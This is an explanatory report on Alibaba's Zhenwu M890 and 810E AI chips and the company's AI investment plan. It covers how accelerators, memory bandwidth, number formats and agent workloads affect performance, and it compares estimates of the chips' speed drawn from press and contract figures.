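# Alibaba's Zhenwu M890 AI chip and its $53 billion AI investment plan

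## What Alibaba announced on 20 May 2026, and the background

On 20 May 2026, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud-computing group Alibaba presented a new AI chip, server and model at its annual cloud summit in Hangzhou. The chip, the Zhenwu M890, comes from Alibaba's chip-design subsidiary T-Head. According to Alibaba (2026), it has three times the performance of its predecessor, the Zhenwu 810E. The server, the Panjiu AL128, combines 128 of these chips in a single rack. The model, Qwen3.7-Max, is a large language model for programming and long, multi-step tasks. Alibaba is funding such hardware through a plan to spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years.

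Alibaba (2025) had already announced this plan on 24 February 2025, fifteen months before the summit, saying the sum exceeded everything it had spent on AI and cloud computing in the previous decade. Reuters' *Alibaba unveils new AI chip in push for domestic alternatives* (2026) correctly dated the pledge to 2025. Xataka's *Alibaba tiene listo al fin el chip para IA*, a Spanish article from October 2026, conflates the two announcements and presents the 380 billion yuan as a new commitment for the next three years.

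CnTechPost's *Alibaba releases new AI chip, stepping up hardware race* (2026) reported that Alibaba also promised a new Zhenwu chip every year. Alibaba showed the next one, the V900, in September 2026. Its mass production and commercial release are due in the first quarter of 2027, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Alibaba says its new Zhenwu V900 is China's most powerful AI chip* (2026), so the M890 is still the newest Zhenwu chip on the market at the end of 2026.

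### What an AI accelerator does

A large language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters. Running the model means repeatedly multiplying incoming data by those numbers, which are arranged in tables called matrices. An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor specialized for this multiplication. *How to Think About TPUs*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* by Google DeepMind engineers, describes Google's accelerator as little more than a core for matrix multiplication attached to a stack of fast memory. That description also broadly fits Nvidia's and Alibaba's chips.

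Engineers measure a chip's arithmetic speed in TFLOPS, or trillions of operations per second. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, has a peak of about 989 TFLOPS on 16-bit numbers, according to How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines*. Nvidia's data sheet lists roughly twice that number, but the higher figure applies only to matrices with a regular pattern of zeros. In practice the chip reaches 80 to 85% of its peak. A TFLOPS figure is close to useless for comparing two chips unless you know the number format. Google's TPU v5e, for example, does 197 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 394 trillion on 8-bit ones.

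The format is the number of bits the chip uses for each number. FP32 uses 32 bits, FP16 uses 16, and so on down to FP4. Since a byte has eight bits, one billion parameters take 2 GB of memory in FP16, 1 GB in FP8 and 0.5 GB in FP4. Using fewer bits means less data to move and faster arithmetic, but it reduces precision. Four bits can encode only sixteen levels, as Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit*, so accuracy depends on how the software scales those levels. Nvidia's 4-bit format gives every block of 16 numbers a shared 8-bit multiplier. This adds half a bit per number, so one billion parameters need around 0.56 GB. Nvidia's *Introducing NVFP4 for Efficient and Accurate Low-Precision Inference* therefore gives the memory saving over FP16 as about 3.5 times rather than four. Nvidia reports an accuracy loss of 1% or less compared with FP8 on one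 large model, DeepSeek-R1. Alibaba's chip also handles FP4 in hardware, though its version may differ from Nvidia's.

Accelerators are used for both training and inference. Training adjusts a model's parameters by running enormous amounts of data through it, while inference runs the finished model to produce answers. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) explains that inference has two phases, which strain the chip in quite different ways. During prefill, the model processes the whole prompt at once, which resembles training, and the speed of the arithmetic is usually the limit. During decode, the model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and memory limits the speed.

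To write each token, the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory. The textbook's example is a model with 200 billion parameters in a 16-bit format, or 400 GB, which engineers have spread over 32 of Google's older TPU v4 chips. Each chip holds 12.5 GB and has a memory bandwidth, the rate at which it reads its own memory, of about 1.2 TB per second. Every token therefore takes at least 10 milliseconds, however fast the chip does the arithmetic.

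For this reason, accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory dies, with several stacks in a package right beside the processor. According to Ma and Patterson, one stack of the 2022 generation (HBM3) moves 819 GB per second, compared with 51 GB per second for an ordinary DDR5 server module. Even so, they calculate that the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's chips rose only 17-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their arithmetic speed, measured on 64-bit numbers, rose 80-fold.

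Operators get around part of this problem by batching requests, so that the chip reads the parameters once for the whole batch. An H100 can read 3.35 TB per second and perform 989 trillion operations per second, or about 295 operations for every byte it reads. In a 16-bit format, each parameter takes two bytes and needs two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition, which is one operation per byte. The chip is therefore fully used only when it works on roughly 300 tokens at once. However, each additional request also needs some memory of its own, so memory capacity limits the size of the batch.

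Inter-chip bandwidth is the speed at which one accelerator exchanges data with others. It matters because the largest models do not fit on one chip. Xataka reports that Qwen3.8-Max, the model that followed Qwen3.7-Max, has 2.4 trillion parameters. Even in FP4, those take up 1,200 GB, which would fill more than eight M890s at 144 GB each. Chips that share a model must constantly pass partial results to one another over links that are much slower than memory. On Google's TPU v5p, according to the textbook, memory is about 25 times faster, at 2.5 TB per second against 100 GB per second along one axis of the network. The 800 GB per second that Alibaba quotes for the M890 is a link speed, so it is not comparable with the H100's 3.35 TB per second, which is a memory speed.

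### Why agents load the hardware differently

Alibaba aimed the M890 at AI agents, which carry out tasks rather than just answering questions as a chatbot does. In an agent, the model reasons about what to do, calls a tool (to run a program or search the web, for example), reads the result and decides on the next step, often dozens of times. Each round is a new request to the model and adds the latest result to its context, the text it must take into account.

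Alibaba (2026) said in its press release that agents need three things from a chip: a large working memory to retain context, fast communication so that several agents can coordinate, and low-precision arithmetic to increase speed and reduce cost. There is strong evidence that agents need a large memory.

While a model writes, the server stores intermediate results for every token of the context, which saves it from working through the whole text again for each new word. This store, the key-value cache, grows in step with the context. *SAGA*, a 2026 paper on scheduling agents' requests, contains the numbers for Llama-3-70B, a model of 70 billion parameters from Meta. The model has 80 layers, and in each it keeps 8 keys and 8 values of 128 numbers per token, at two bytes per number:

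2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes per token

A context of 32,768 tokens thus takes about 10.7 GB, the figure in *SAGA* (2026).

Real agents use contexts well beyond that length. In *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure*, Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) analysed 11.7 million requests from a commercial agent platform that runs on more than 10,000 GPUs. The median request had 70,026 input tokens, which would take up 23 GB at Llama's rate. With the model's parameters in FP8, an M890 would have room for three such contexts and little else. Memory use appears to be on a similar scale for a more recent model. In *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that the cache for one session of the coding agent Claude Code, running on DeepSeek-V4, could take up to 11 GB of GPU memory.

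*Lachesis* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) puts the peak context of an agent's task at 29 times that of an ordinary chatbot conversation. The paper also simulates a server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, at a context of 128,000 tokens and with a generous time limit per token. The server's memory was full when each step took only 21 to 25% of the time allowed, so more memory would have let it take on more agents, but faster arithmetic would not. This result is simulated and assumes that nobody is waiting for each word, which is true of much agent work.

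Agents also time their requests differently from people. A person reads an answer before typing the next question, whereas an agent sends its next request once a tool has finished. On the platform that Zheng and colleagues studied, the median interval between the starts of two requests was 8.3 seconds in automatic tool loops and 17 seconds for messages from users. The median answer was 188 tokens long. A typical request therefore has a very long context and a short answer, after which the accelerator is free until the tool returns. The median request found 98.1% of its input already in the cache. This saves a lot of computation, but if the server has cleared the cache to make room, it must compute everything again. Chang and colleagues found sessions that sat idle for minutes or even hours between steps while the system kept holding their data.

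Alibaba's second need, fast communication between agents, is harder to credit as the company put it. Agents often hand parts of a task to others. A lead agent may start several sub-agents, each with its own context, and Yang and colleagues count this among the reasons memory runs short. But the agents pass text to one another, and a thousand tokens of text take up only a few kilobytes, a trivial load for any modern link. The agents also don't necessarily work at the same time. Zheng and colleagues found that only 0.225% of pairs overlapped among requests that branched off from the same point. Their data cover one platform over two weeks, and systems that run many sub-agents side by side may well look different.

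The size of the models is the better argument for fast links. A model that spans many chips uses the links for every token it generates, whether an agent or a person sent the request. Ma and Patterson add that chips exchange small, frequent messages during decode, so a link's latency often matters more than its bandwidth. This qualification is important for reading Alibaba's specifications.

A faster accelerator does not speed up the tools that an AI agent uses. Chang and colleagues, a team in Hong Kong with co-authors at Alibaba and ByteDance, measured ten agent applications. In five of them, the tools and their environments took at least as much time as the model. For an agent that operates a desktop computer, the simulated desktop alone took over 70% of the time, so a chip three times as fast would shorten such a task only a little.

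### Alibaba, its cloud and T-Head

Most people in China know Alibaba for its shopping sites, such as Taobao. Its subsidiary Alibaba Cloud rents out computing power and software. In January 2026 the subsidiary had more than five million customers and data centres in 29 regions, according to Geopolitechs' *Zhenwu AI chip and Alibaba's three-pillar AI stack*, an openly enthusiastic commentary on the company. Alibaba also develops a family of AI models called Qwen. It publishes some of them for anyone to download and sells access to others through a platform called Bailian in China and Model Studio elsewhere. By October 2026 it was training Qwen 4, according to *Alibaba unveils roadmap on full-stack AI strategy* (2026).

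T-Head supplies the chips. Alibaba aims to design the processor, install it in its own data centres and run its own models on it, so that each part brings business to the others. Geopolitechs argues that only Google and Alibaba have real strength in all three areas of AI chips, cloud and models. That is too generous to Alibaba, since Huawei also has all three, but the comparison with Google fairly describes what Alibaba is trying to do.

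Alibaba's chip business predates the current AI boom. In April 2018 the company announced a neural-network chip, the Ali-NPU, which it expected to be ten times faster than mainstream AI chips, and soon afterwards it bought the chipmaker C-SKY Microsystems. On 19 September 2018 its chief technology officer, Jeff Zhang, announced a subsidiary that would combine C-SKY with the chip work of Alibaba's research arm, the DAMO Academy (TechNode, 2018). The subsidiary is called Pingtouge ("honey badger") in Chinese and T-Head in English.

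T-Head's first AI chip followed a year later. Alibaba (2019) presented the Hanguang 800 on 25 September 2019 as a chip for inference only, and was already using it for product search, translation, recommendations and advertising. Merchants were uploading about a billion product images to Taobao every day, and the company said the chip cut the time needed to sort them from an hour to five minutes. On ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition model, one chip processed 78,563 images per second. In slides for the Hot Chips conference, Alibaba (2020) listed a peak of 825 trillion operations per second on 8-bit integers, against 624 trillion for Nvidia's A100 without the speedup from sparsity. The comparison favors the Hanguang somewhat, because the A100 could also train models. XuanTie, a line of general-purpose processors that use the open RISC-V instruction set, also carries T-Head's name. The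 DAMO Academy released the line's C950 model in March 2026, as Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Chip Design to Meet Surging Demand for AI* (2026) reported.

Chinese companies cannot buy Nvidia's best accelerators because Washington bans the sale of the most powerful American processors to Chinese customers. According to Xataka, Beijing also asked companies in October 2024 to use Chinese chips where they could, and ten months later it required at least half of the chips in state-owned data centres' servers to be Chinese.

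## The Zhenwu 810E, the chip the M890 is measured against

T-Head has never published a speed for the 810E, so the threefold gain that Alibaba claims for the M890 has no official baseline. The best available estimate of the 810E's speed comes from a data-centre contract and depends on an assumption about the number format.

### How the chip became public

On 29 August 2025 the Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that Alibaba was testing a new chip for a broader range of inference tasks than its older chips could handle. A Chinese company was manufacturing the chip. *Alibaba Develops New AI Inference Chip* (Sophia, 2025), which relayed the story for Reuters, did not name the chip, and Alibaba did not respond to a request for comment.

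The chip was probably the one shown on state television eighteen days later. On 16 September CCTV covered Premier Li Qiang's visit to a data centre of the telecoms company China Unicom in Xining, in the western province of Qinghai. According to *Alibaba lands China Unicom as flagship client for its AI chips*, the report briefly showed a board about the site's Alibaba chips and also showed a table comparing Chinese accelerators with Nvidia's. TrendForce's *Alibaba T-Head PPU Lands China Unicom Deal, Reportedly Matches NVIDIA H20 Performance* (2025) lists T-Head's "PPU" (parallel processing unit), Huawei's Ascend 910B and Biren's 104P among the Chinese entries. The Nvidia entries were the A800 and the H20, which Nvidia had weakened so that it could sell them in China under American export rules.

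T-Head itself said nothing about the chip's specifications until the morning of 29 January 2026, when it quietly added the Zhenwu 810E to its website. Caixin Global's *Alibaba Unveils New AI Chip to Rival Nvidia’s China Offerings* (2026) identified the 810E as the PPU from the broadcast.

Geopolitechs points out that the chip had been running at scale inside Alibaba Cloud long before the listing. Alibaba Cloud's *SDK release notes* suggest that it was past the laboratory stage even before the Wall Street Journal described it as being in testing. The entry for version 1.5.1 describes two inference programs, vLLM 0.8.5 and SGLang 0.4.6, as recently released. Both came out in April 2025, and the same set of notes already covers servers with sixteen 810E cards.

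### The specifications and where they come from

| | Zhenwu 810E | Nvidia A800 | Nvidia H20 | Source for the 810E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 96 GB HBM2e | 80 GB HBM2e | 96 GB HBM3 | T-Head, broadcast |
| Inter-chip bandwidth | 700 GB/s | 400 GB/s | 900 GB/s | T-Head, broadcast |
| Connection to the server | PCIe 5.0 | PCIe 4.0 | PCIe 5.0 | Press accounts of the broadcast |
| Power | 400 W | 400 W | 550 W | Press accounts of the broadcast |
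| Peak speed in FP16 | not published | 312 TFLOPS | 148 TFLOPS | none |

Only the figures in the first two rows come from T-Head. Chen (2026), in *T-Head Unveils Specs of Its AI Chip*, took the memory and inter-chip bandwidth from the company's website. The 400 W figure comes from Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba’s AI chip goes head-to-head with Nvidia H20*, which credits the South China Morning Post's reading of the screen. The inter-chip bandwidths in the Nvidia columns come from EEFocus' *国产 AI 芯片 “破局”,央视曝光平头哥、华为追平英伟达,全球算力格局重塑* (2025). The power and PCIe figures come from 21CTO's *Alibaba’s PPU Chip Outperforms NVIDIA A800*, a digest of Chinese reports and a weaker source. The A800's speed is that of the A100, which Nvidia turned into the A800 by slowing the links between chips.

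The table has no row for memory bandwidth because T-Head has not published that either, which makes the chip's decode speed hard to judge. Tom's Hardware puts the H20's bandwidth at roughly 4.0 TB per second. The A800 uses the same type of memory as the 810E and reads its 80 GB at about 2 TB per second. If the 810E's memory runs at the same rate per gigabyte, it would reach about 2.4 TB per second and need 40 milliseconds to read through its whole memory, against 24 for the H20. This is a rough estimate, but the H20 very likely has some advantage because it uses newer HBM3 memory.

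For matrix multiplication, the software notes list 8-bit integers (INT8), two 16-bit formats (FP16 and BF16) and TF32, a reduced-precision version of FP32. They do not list FP8 or FP4. Alibaba's software can store parameters in four bits on the 810E, but it pairs them with 16-bit working data, so this saves memory without speeding up the arithmetic.

DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, which take up 1,342 GB in BF16. A server with sixteen 810Es has 1,536 GB of memory, which leaves less than 200 GB for the contexts of all users. Alibaba Cloud therefore advises customers to run an INT8 version of the model, which would leave about 865 GB.

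### The speed implied by the Sanjiangyuan contract

The Xining data centre is called Sanjiangyuan. According to TrendForce, which relied on EE Times China's account of the broadcast, Alibaba Cloud signed a contract there for 1,024 servers with 16,384 T-Head cards and 1,945 PFLOPS in total. The speed per card follows by division:

1,945,000 TFLOPS ÷ 16,384 cards ≈ 119 TFLOPS per card

The contract works out at sixteen cards per server, which matches the 810E servers in Alibaba Cloud's software notes. The total also fits with other accounts. Reuters' *China spotlights major data center project using domestic chips* took from CCTV's images a figure of 3,579 PFLOPS from nearly 23,000 chips, about 72% of them from T-Head. 21CTO has the breakdown by supplier:

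| Chip supplier | Servers | Cards | PFLOPS | TFLOPS per card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-Head | 1,024 | 16,384 | 1,945 | 119 |
| MetaX | 512 | 4,096 | 984 | 240 |
| Biren | 83 | 1,328 | 450 | 339 |
| Zhonghao Xinying | 128 | 1,024 | 200 | 195 |

The last column is calculated by division, and the 1,024 cards for Zhonghao Xinying are what remains of the 22,832 in the contracts after subtracting the other rows. 21CTO prints the total as 3,479 PFLOPS, which must be an error, because the rows add up to 3,579, the total Reuters gives. Reuters describes this capacity as already built, but TrendForce and 21CTO describe signed contracts, so some of the cards may not have been running yet.

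T-Head supplied 72% of the cards but only 54% of the computing power, and its card is the slowest of the four. These figures are hard to reconcile with the enthusiastic coverage of the PPU, unless the suppliers measured computing power in different number formats.

None of these accounts states the number format, but the MetaX row gives the best hint. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026), a paper on measuring the capacity of AI data centres, lists a MetaX card at 240 TFLOPS in FP16 without speedup from sparsity, the same figure the contract implies. If China Unicom counted every supplier's cards this way, the 810E does 119 TFLOPS in FP16.

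The H20 reaches 148 TFLOPS in FP16. Chiao's *GPU Performance (Data Sheets) Quick Reference (2023)* listed this figure while the chip was still a rumor, next to an American export threshold equivalent to 150 TFLOPS. Nvidia had evidently designed the H20 to stay just below that threshold. On this reading, the 810E has about 80% of the H20's arithmetic speed and 38% of the A800's.

*Alibaba's T-Head builds China's Nvidia alternative* (Peddie, 2026) puts the M890 at 0.6 PFLOPS (600 TFLOPS) in FP16, which casts doubt on the estimate of 119 TFLOPS for the 810E. If the M890 is three times as fast in that format, the 810E should reach 200 TFLOPS. Either Peddie's figure or the estimate is wrong or in another format, or Alibaba's factor of three does not refer to peak FP16 speed. The contract might, for instance, count T-Head's cards in TF32, which Nvidia's A100 runs at half its FP16 speed. The same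 ratio would give the 810E about 237 TFLOPS in FP16, well above the H20. The evidence supports a range of roughly 120 to 240 TFLOPS, with the lower end better documented.

### The claim that it matches the H20

Most articles about the 810E compare it with the H20, but the comparison does not seem to come from T-Head's website. Li (2026), in *阿里自研AI芯片“真武”亮相 “通云哥”黄金三角浮出水面*, an article on the Chinese news site Huanqiu, credits the website with the memory, the inter-chip bandwidth and the intended uses, but credits unnamed industry insiders with the claim that the chip beats the A800 and equals the H20 on "key parameters". TechNode's *Alibaba's T-Head unveils self-developed AI chip Zhenwu 810E* (2026) also credits insiders, while Chen states the parity as fact without a source. Many of the articles from that day have the same list of customers and the same comparison, so they probably come from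 a single briefing and should not count as independent confirmations.

The claim also makes little sense if it refers to arithmetic speed. The A800 is more than twice as fast as the H20 in FP16, so a chip that equals the H20 cannot also beat the A800. The claim makes sense only for memory capacity and inter-chip bandwidth, where the H20 is ahead of the A800 and the 810E is between them or level with the H20. Caixin Global reports more accurately that the 810E's hardware parameters place it between the two Nvidia chips.

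Li and TechNode add that an upgraded version of the chip outperforms the A100, a claim Li attributes to foreign media. The claim is odd if the standard version already beats the A800, because the A800 and the A100 do arithmetic equally fast.

Tom's Hardware called the television table a benchmark, but noted that the broadcast gave no test method or raw results. A benchmark would have to run the same model on both chips and measure something such as tokens per second. T-Head has not published such a test for the 810E, nor its peak speed in any format. EEFocus concluded from the table that Chinese AI chips had become the better option, but a comparison of memory and links cannot show this.

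Alibaba has since conceded that its chips are not as good as Nvidia's or AMD's and might never be, according to *Alibaba admits its AI chips are inferior* (2026), a news digest from March of that year. It planned to compensate by tuning its hardware and software together. The concession is consistent with parity with the H20, which is far weaker than the chips Nvidia sells elsewhere.

### Where the chip runs, and whether it trains models

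There is much better evidence that the 810E is widely used. At the time of the listing, Alibaba Cloud had several clusters of at least ten thousand 810Es each and was serving over 400 customers with them. Li names the electricity company State Grid, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the carmaker XPeng and the social network Sina Weibo. Some English accounts, including TrendForce's *Alibaba T-Head Unveils New AI Chip Said to Match NVIDIA H20* (2026), describe clusters of "tens of thousands" of chips. That looks like a mistranslation, because Li's Chinese term, *wanka*, means ten thousand cards. The customer count is also a poor measure of how much work each customer runs on the chip, because customers rent it through Alibaba's cloud along with other services.

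In April 2026 Alibaba and China Telecom opened a data centre with 10,000 Zhenwu chips in Shaoguan, in the southern province of Guangdong. Quartz (2026) reported that, according to Alibaba, the data centre could handle models with hundreds of billions of parameters. The chips were presumably 810Es, since the M890 came out only in May.

Early reports described the 810E as an inference chip. The Wall Street Journal mentioned only inference tasks, and the analyst Jon Peddie called the chip an accelerator for high-volume inference (*Alibaba’s T-Head PPU*). Even after the listing, Caixin Global's *Alibaba’s New Processor Shows Applications Are Key to AI Chip Success* (2026) defined a PPU as a chip designed for inference with large language models.

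T-Head's website, by contrast, lists training, inference and autonomous driving as uses, and Alibaba told Chen's outlet, Yicai, that it was already using the 810E to train and run Qwen. Earlier, in September 2025, TrendForce cited a report by The Information that Alibaba had begun training models on its own chips, partly in place of Nvidia's.

The software notes suggest that the 810E is used for training as well as inference, as Alibaba says. They cover Megatron and DeepSpeed, two standard tools for training large models across many chips, and describe a program that finds the best order of 810E cards for a Megatron training run. One entry describes a fix for a fault that made training freeze while saving a model's parameters.

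The 810E's share of Qwen's training is much less clear. "Training" can mean building a model from nothing, which occupies thousands of chips for weeks, or adjusting a finished one, which takes far less computing. In its statement to Yicai, Alibaba did not specify which Qwen models it meant or what share of the work ran on Nvidia's hardware. Even Geopolitechs found the public information on training limited and treated a Qwen model trained partly or wholly on PPUs as something for the future.

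## The Zhenwu M890 and what is known of its performance

Alibaba has disclosed the M890's memory capacity, the speed of its links to other chips and the number formats it supports, but not its computing speed or memory bandwidth. Plausible estimates of its 16-bit computing speed range from about 300 to 700 TFLOPS, all well above Nvidia's H20 and well below the H100 and H200.

### The specifications

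Alibaba's press release gives the chip's memory, inter-chip bandwidth and range of formats. The Russian site ServerNews adds that the chip has eight links to other chips. Its article *Китайский конкурент NVIDIA H20* lists seven for the 810E.

| | Zhenwu M890 | Zhenwu 810E | Source for the M890 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 144 GB | 96 GB | Alibaba |
| Memory type | HBM3 | HBM2e | Press reports |
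| Memory bandwidth | not published | not published | none |
| Inter-chip bandwidth | 800 GB/s | 700 GB/s | Alibaba |
| Links to other chips | 8 | 7 | ServerNews |
| Formats for matrices | FP32 to FP4 | TF32 to INT8 | Alibaba |
| Peak speed in FP16 | not published | not published | none |
| Power | not published | 400 W (press) | none |

Alibaba does not name the type of memory. TrendForce's *Alibaba T-Head Unveils Zhenwu M890 With 3× Performance* reports HBM, while Mujtaba's *Alibaba Targets NVIDIA's Hopper With Zhenwu M890 AI Chip* and Peddie both specify HBM3. HBM3 is plausible because six stacks of 24 GB, a common size, would make exactly 144 GB.

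Inter-chip bandwidth rose only slightly, from 700 GB/s over seven links to 800 GB/s over eight. Both work out to 100 GB/s per link, so T-Head seems to have added one link of the same speed. The number of chips that can communicate at this speed rose much more, from 16 to 64, because of a new switch chip. This increase matters for training and for models too big for a few chips.

Its number formats are the clearest technical advance over the 810E, which has no hardware support for FP8 or FP4. ServerNews lists FP32, BF16 and FP16 for training, and FP8, FP4, INT8 and INT4 for inference. *阿里云灵骏真武 M890 超节点实例正式上线，64 卡可承载十万亿参数大模型* (钟, 2026) has the fullest specification list, for a cloud version called the M890P, and identifies the 4-bit format as MXFP4. MXFP4 is an open industry standard that works like Nvidia's 4-bit format, except that 32 numbers share each multiplier instead of 16, so a billion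 parameters take 0.53 GB.

Alibaba says that 64 M890s, with 9,216 GB of memory between them, can run a model with ten trillion parameters. This depends on storing the model in MXFP4, a four-bit format, where it needs about 5,300 GB and leaves 3,900 GB for users' contexts. In FP8 the model would need 10,000 GB and would not fit. The arithmetic is correct, but the claim holds only for a model that still works well at four bits.

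On Nvidia's chips, halving the number of bits typically doubles the speed. T-Head has not said whether this is true of the M890. Mujtaba concludes from the list of formats that the M890 is comparable in capability to Rubin, Nvidia's 2026 generation, but two chips can support the same formats and run them at very different speeds.

When Alibaba began renting out M890s in August, TechRadar's *Rent a supernode by the hour* found no public price, no information on power consumption and hardly any benchmarks. Qu's *Alibaba unveils new AI chip, upgrades AI model* reports that Alibaba's management has told investors that the company's own chips offer "the highest value for money compute power". Outsiders cannot check this without a price, a power figure and a speed. The omissions look deliberate, since Alibaba left out the same things when it presented the V900 four months later. Downing (2026),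 in *Alibaba unveils Zhenwu V900 AI accelerator*, noted that Alibaba had still not given even a theoretical speed for that chip.

### Three estimates of the arithmetic speed

The simplest estimate assumes that the M890 has three times the performance of the 810E, as Alibaba claims. The Sanjiangyuan contract implies 119 TFLOPS per 810E, which would put the M890 at about 356 TFLOPS. If the contract's figure is for TF32 operations, the 810E would be twice as fast in FP16 and the M890 would reach about 712 TFLOPS.

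Mujtaba writes that the M890 is three times faster than Nvidia's H20, which would put the M890 at 444 TFLOPS. This claim probably comes from the often repeated statement that the 810E matches the H20, multiplied by three. This is the weakest of the estimates because there is no good evidence that the 810E and the H20 match in arithmetic performance.

The third figure is 600 TFLOPS in FP16. Mujtaba and Peddie both give it without a source, and it does not appear in Alibaba's press release. Analytics Insight's *Alibaba Launches Zhenwu M890 AI Chip to Boost China’s Domestic Market* reports that Myron Xie, an analyst at the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, said Alibaba had not disclosed the chip's compute performance. The figure should therefore not count as an official specification.

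Mujtaba's comparisons cast doubt on the 600 TFLOPS figure. He calls it comparable to Nvidia's A100 and three times the speed of the H20, but it is almost twice the A100's 312 TFLOPS and four times the H20's 148. The A100 comparison works only if the figure includes the speedup from sparsity (a regular pattern of zeros), which raises the A100 to 624 TFLOPS. If it does, the M890's speed on ordinary matrices would be about 300 TFLOPS. This is a guess, but it explains the A100 comparison better than any other reading.

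| Basis for the M890's FP16 speed | TFLOPS | Share of an H200 |
|---|---|---|
| Press figure, if it includes sparsity | 300 | 30% |
| Three times the 810E, contract in FP16 | 356 | 36% |
| Three times the H20 | 444 | 45% |
| Press figure as printed | 600 | 61% |
| Three times the 810E, contract in TF32 | 712 | 72% |
| *For comparison:* | | |
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 15% |
| Nvidia A100 | 312 | 32% |
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 989 | 100% |

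American export rules use a measure called total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's TFLOPS multiplied by the number of bits in the format. The South China Morning Post gives the H200's TPP as 15,832, which works out to 989 TFLOPS at 16 bits. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory, so the two chips do arithmetic equally fast.

Every estimate that multiplies by three has a further problem, because Alibaba did not say in May what it had measured. Global Times' *China’s first supernode for 2t-parameter models enters service in Ulanqab* reports a more specific company statement from August. In that statement, the factor of three is the gain in training performance for the cloud service, which links 64 chips, in areas such as autonomous driving and embodied intelligence (AI for robots and other machines).

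If that is also what Alibaba meant in May, the factor describes how long certain jobs take, not the chip's peak speed. Faster arithmetic shortens a training job, but so do faster memory, better software and less time spent by chips waiting for one another. The M890 could therefore be three times as fast on these jobs with a peak speed only twice as high. Its peak could also be more than three times as high, if the software does not yet use the new chip fully.

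The M890's ranking against other chips is more certain than any estimate of its speed. The lowest estimate puts it about level with the A100, a chip from 2020, and the highest puts it at less than three quarters of the H200's speed.

### What fits in 144 GB

The effect of the memory is much easier to calculate. For example, Qwen3-235B-A22B, which Alibaba released for public download in 2025, has 235 billion parameters. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that it consists largely of many small sub-networks and uses only a few of them for each token. About 22 billion parameters are active at a time, but all 235 billion must be in memory because the next token may need different ones. At one byte per parameter (FP8 on the M890, INT8 on the 810E), they take up 235 GB.

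The model has 94 layers, and in each of them it stores 4 keys and 4 values of 128 numbers for every token of context. At two bytes per number, this makes:

2 × 94 × 4 × 128 × 2 bytes = 192,512 bytes per token

A session of 131,072 tokens, the longest context that the first version of the model supports, thus takes 25.2 GB.

The parameters alone need three 810Es or two M890s, either of which gives 288 GB of memory. If the software and its temporary data take 10% of that, the remaining 24 GB is slightly too little for one full-length session, so running one needs four 810Es or three M890s. Operators prefer to divide a model among two, four or eight chips because its layers split evenly that way.

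| Chips | Parameters | Left for contexts | Full-length sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 810E | 235 GB (8-bit) | 111 GB | 4 |
| 4 × M890 | 235 GB (8-bit) | 283 GB | 11 |
| 2 × M890 | 235 GB (8-bit) | 24 GB | 0 |
| 2 × M890 | 125 GB (MXFP4) | 134 GB | 5 |

Four M890s have 50% more memory than four of the other chips but can hold almost three times as many sessions. The parameters take up the same space in both cases, so all of the additional memory is available for contexts. For a service with many long sessions, this may well matter more than faster arithmetic.

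Some published estimates overstate how much memory is needed. The blogger manishklach, in *Zhenwu M890*, calculates 84 TB for 32 simultaneous sessions of a million tokens each on a model like Llama-3-70B. He assumes the model stores a separate key and value for each of its 64 attention heads, but Llama-3-70B shares each key and value among eight heads, which reduces the total to about 10.5 TB. He notes that such sharing gives lower figures and argues that his conclusion still holds. It does, because 10.5 TB is more than the combined memory of 64 M890s.

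### Why the generation speed is unknown

To generate a token, the chips must read the active parameters and the whole stored context of the session. For Qwen3-235B-A22B with a full context, that is 22 GB plus 25.2 GB, or about 47 GB. If four chips share the work evenly, each reads nearly 12 GB. The minimum time per token is that amount divided by each chip's memory bandwidth, which T-Head has not published.

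The M890's speed depends heavily on its memory bandwidth, which is uncertain. If the memory is no faster than the rough estimate for the 810E, 2.4 TB per second, each token takes at least 4.9 milliseconds, which limits a single session to about 200 tokens per second. If the chip has six HBM3 stacks that all run at the standard's full 819 GB per second, the bandwidth is 4.9 TB per second and each token takes at least 2.4 milliseconds, which raises the limit to about 400 tokens per second.

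Knowing the M890's arithmetic speed would not help much here. Generating one token at this context length requires roughly 450 billion operations, mostly to compare the new token with the stored context. Four M890s would need 0.3 milliseconds for these operations at 356 TFLOPS each and 0.2 milliseconds at 600 TFLOPS each, so the two disputed speeds differ by only about 0.1 milliseconds per token.

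The 800 GB/s bandwidth between chips, the only bandwidth given in most articles about the M890, cannot replace the missing figure either. When four chips share the model, they combine their partial results twice per layer, or 188 times per token, exchanging about 1.5 MB in total. This transfer takes about two microseconds at 800 GB/s, so the delay before each exchange matters more than the bandwidth.

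Arithmetic speed matters when the model has to read a long prompt. If the server has cleared a session from its cache, it must process all 131,072 tokens again, which takes about 32 quadrillion operations. Four chips running at peak speed would need 23 seconds if that peak is 356 TFLOPS each, or 13 seconds if it is 600. A customer whose sessions usually stay in the cache should first ask Alibaba for the chip's memory bandwidth, while one who submits long new documents should first ask for its TFLOPS.

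### Whether the chip is built for agents

According to Qu, Alibaba calls the M890 "exceptionally" suited to complex agent work because of its large working memory and fast communication. Only the memory is particularly useful for agents. Fast communication and FP4 help any large model, and every feature Alibaba lists would also suit a chip for ordinary chatbots.

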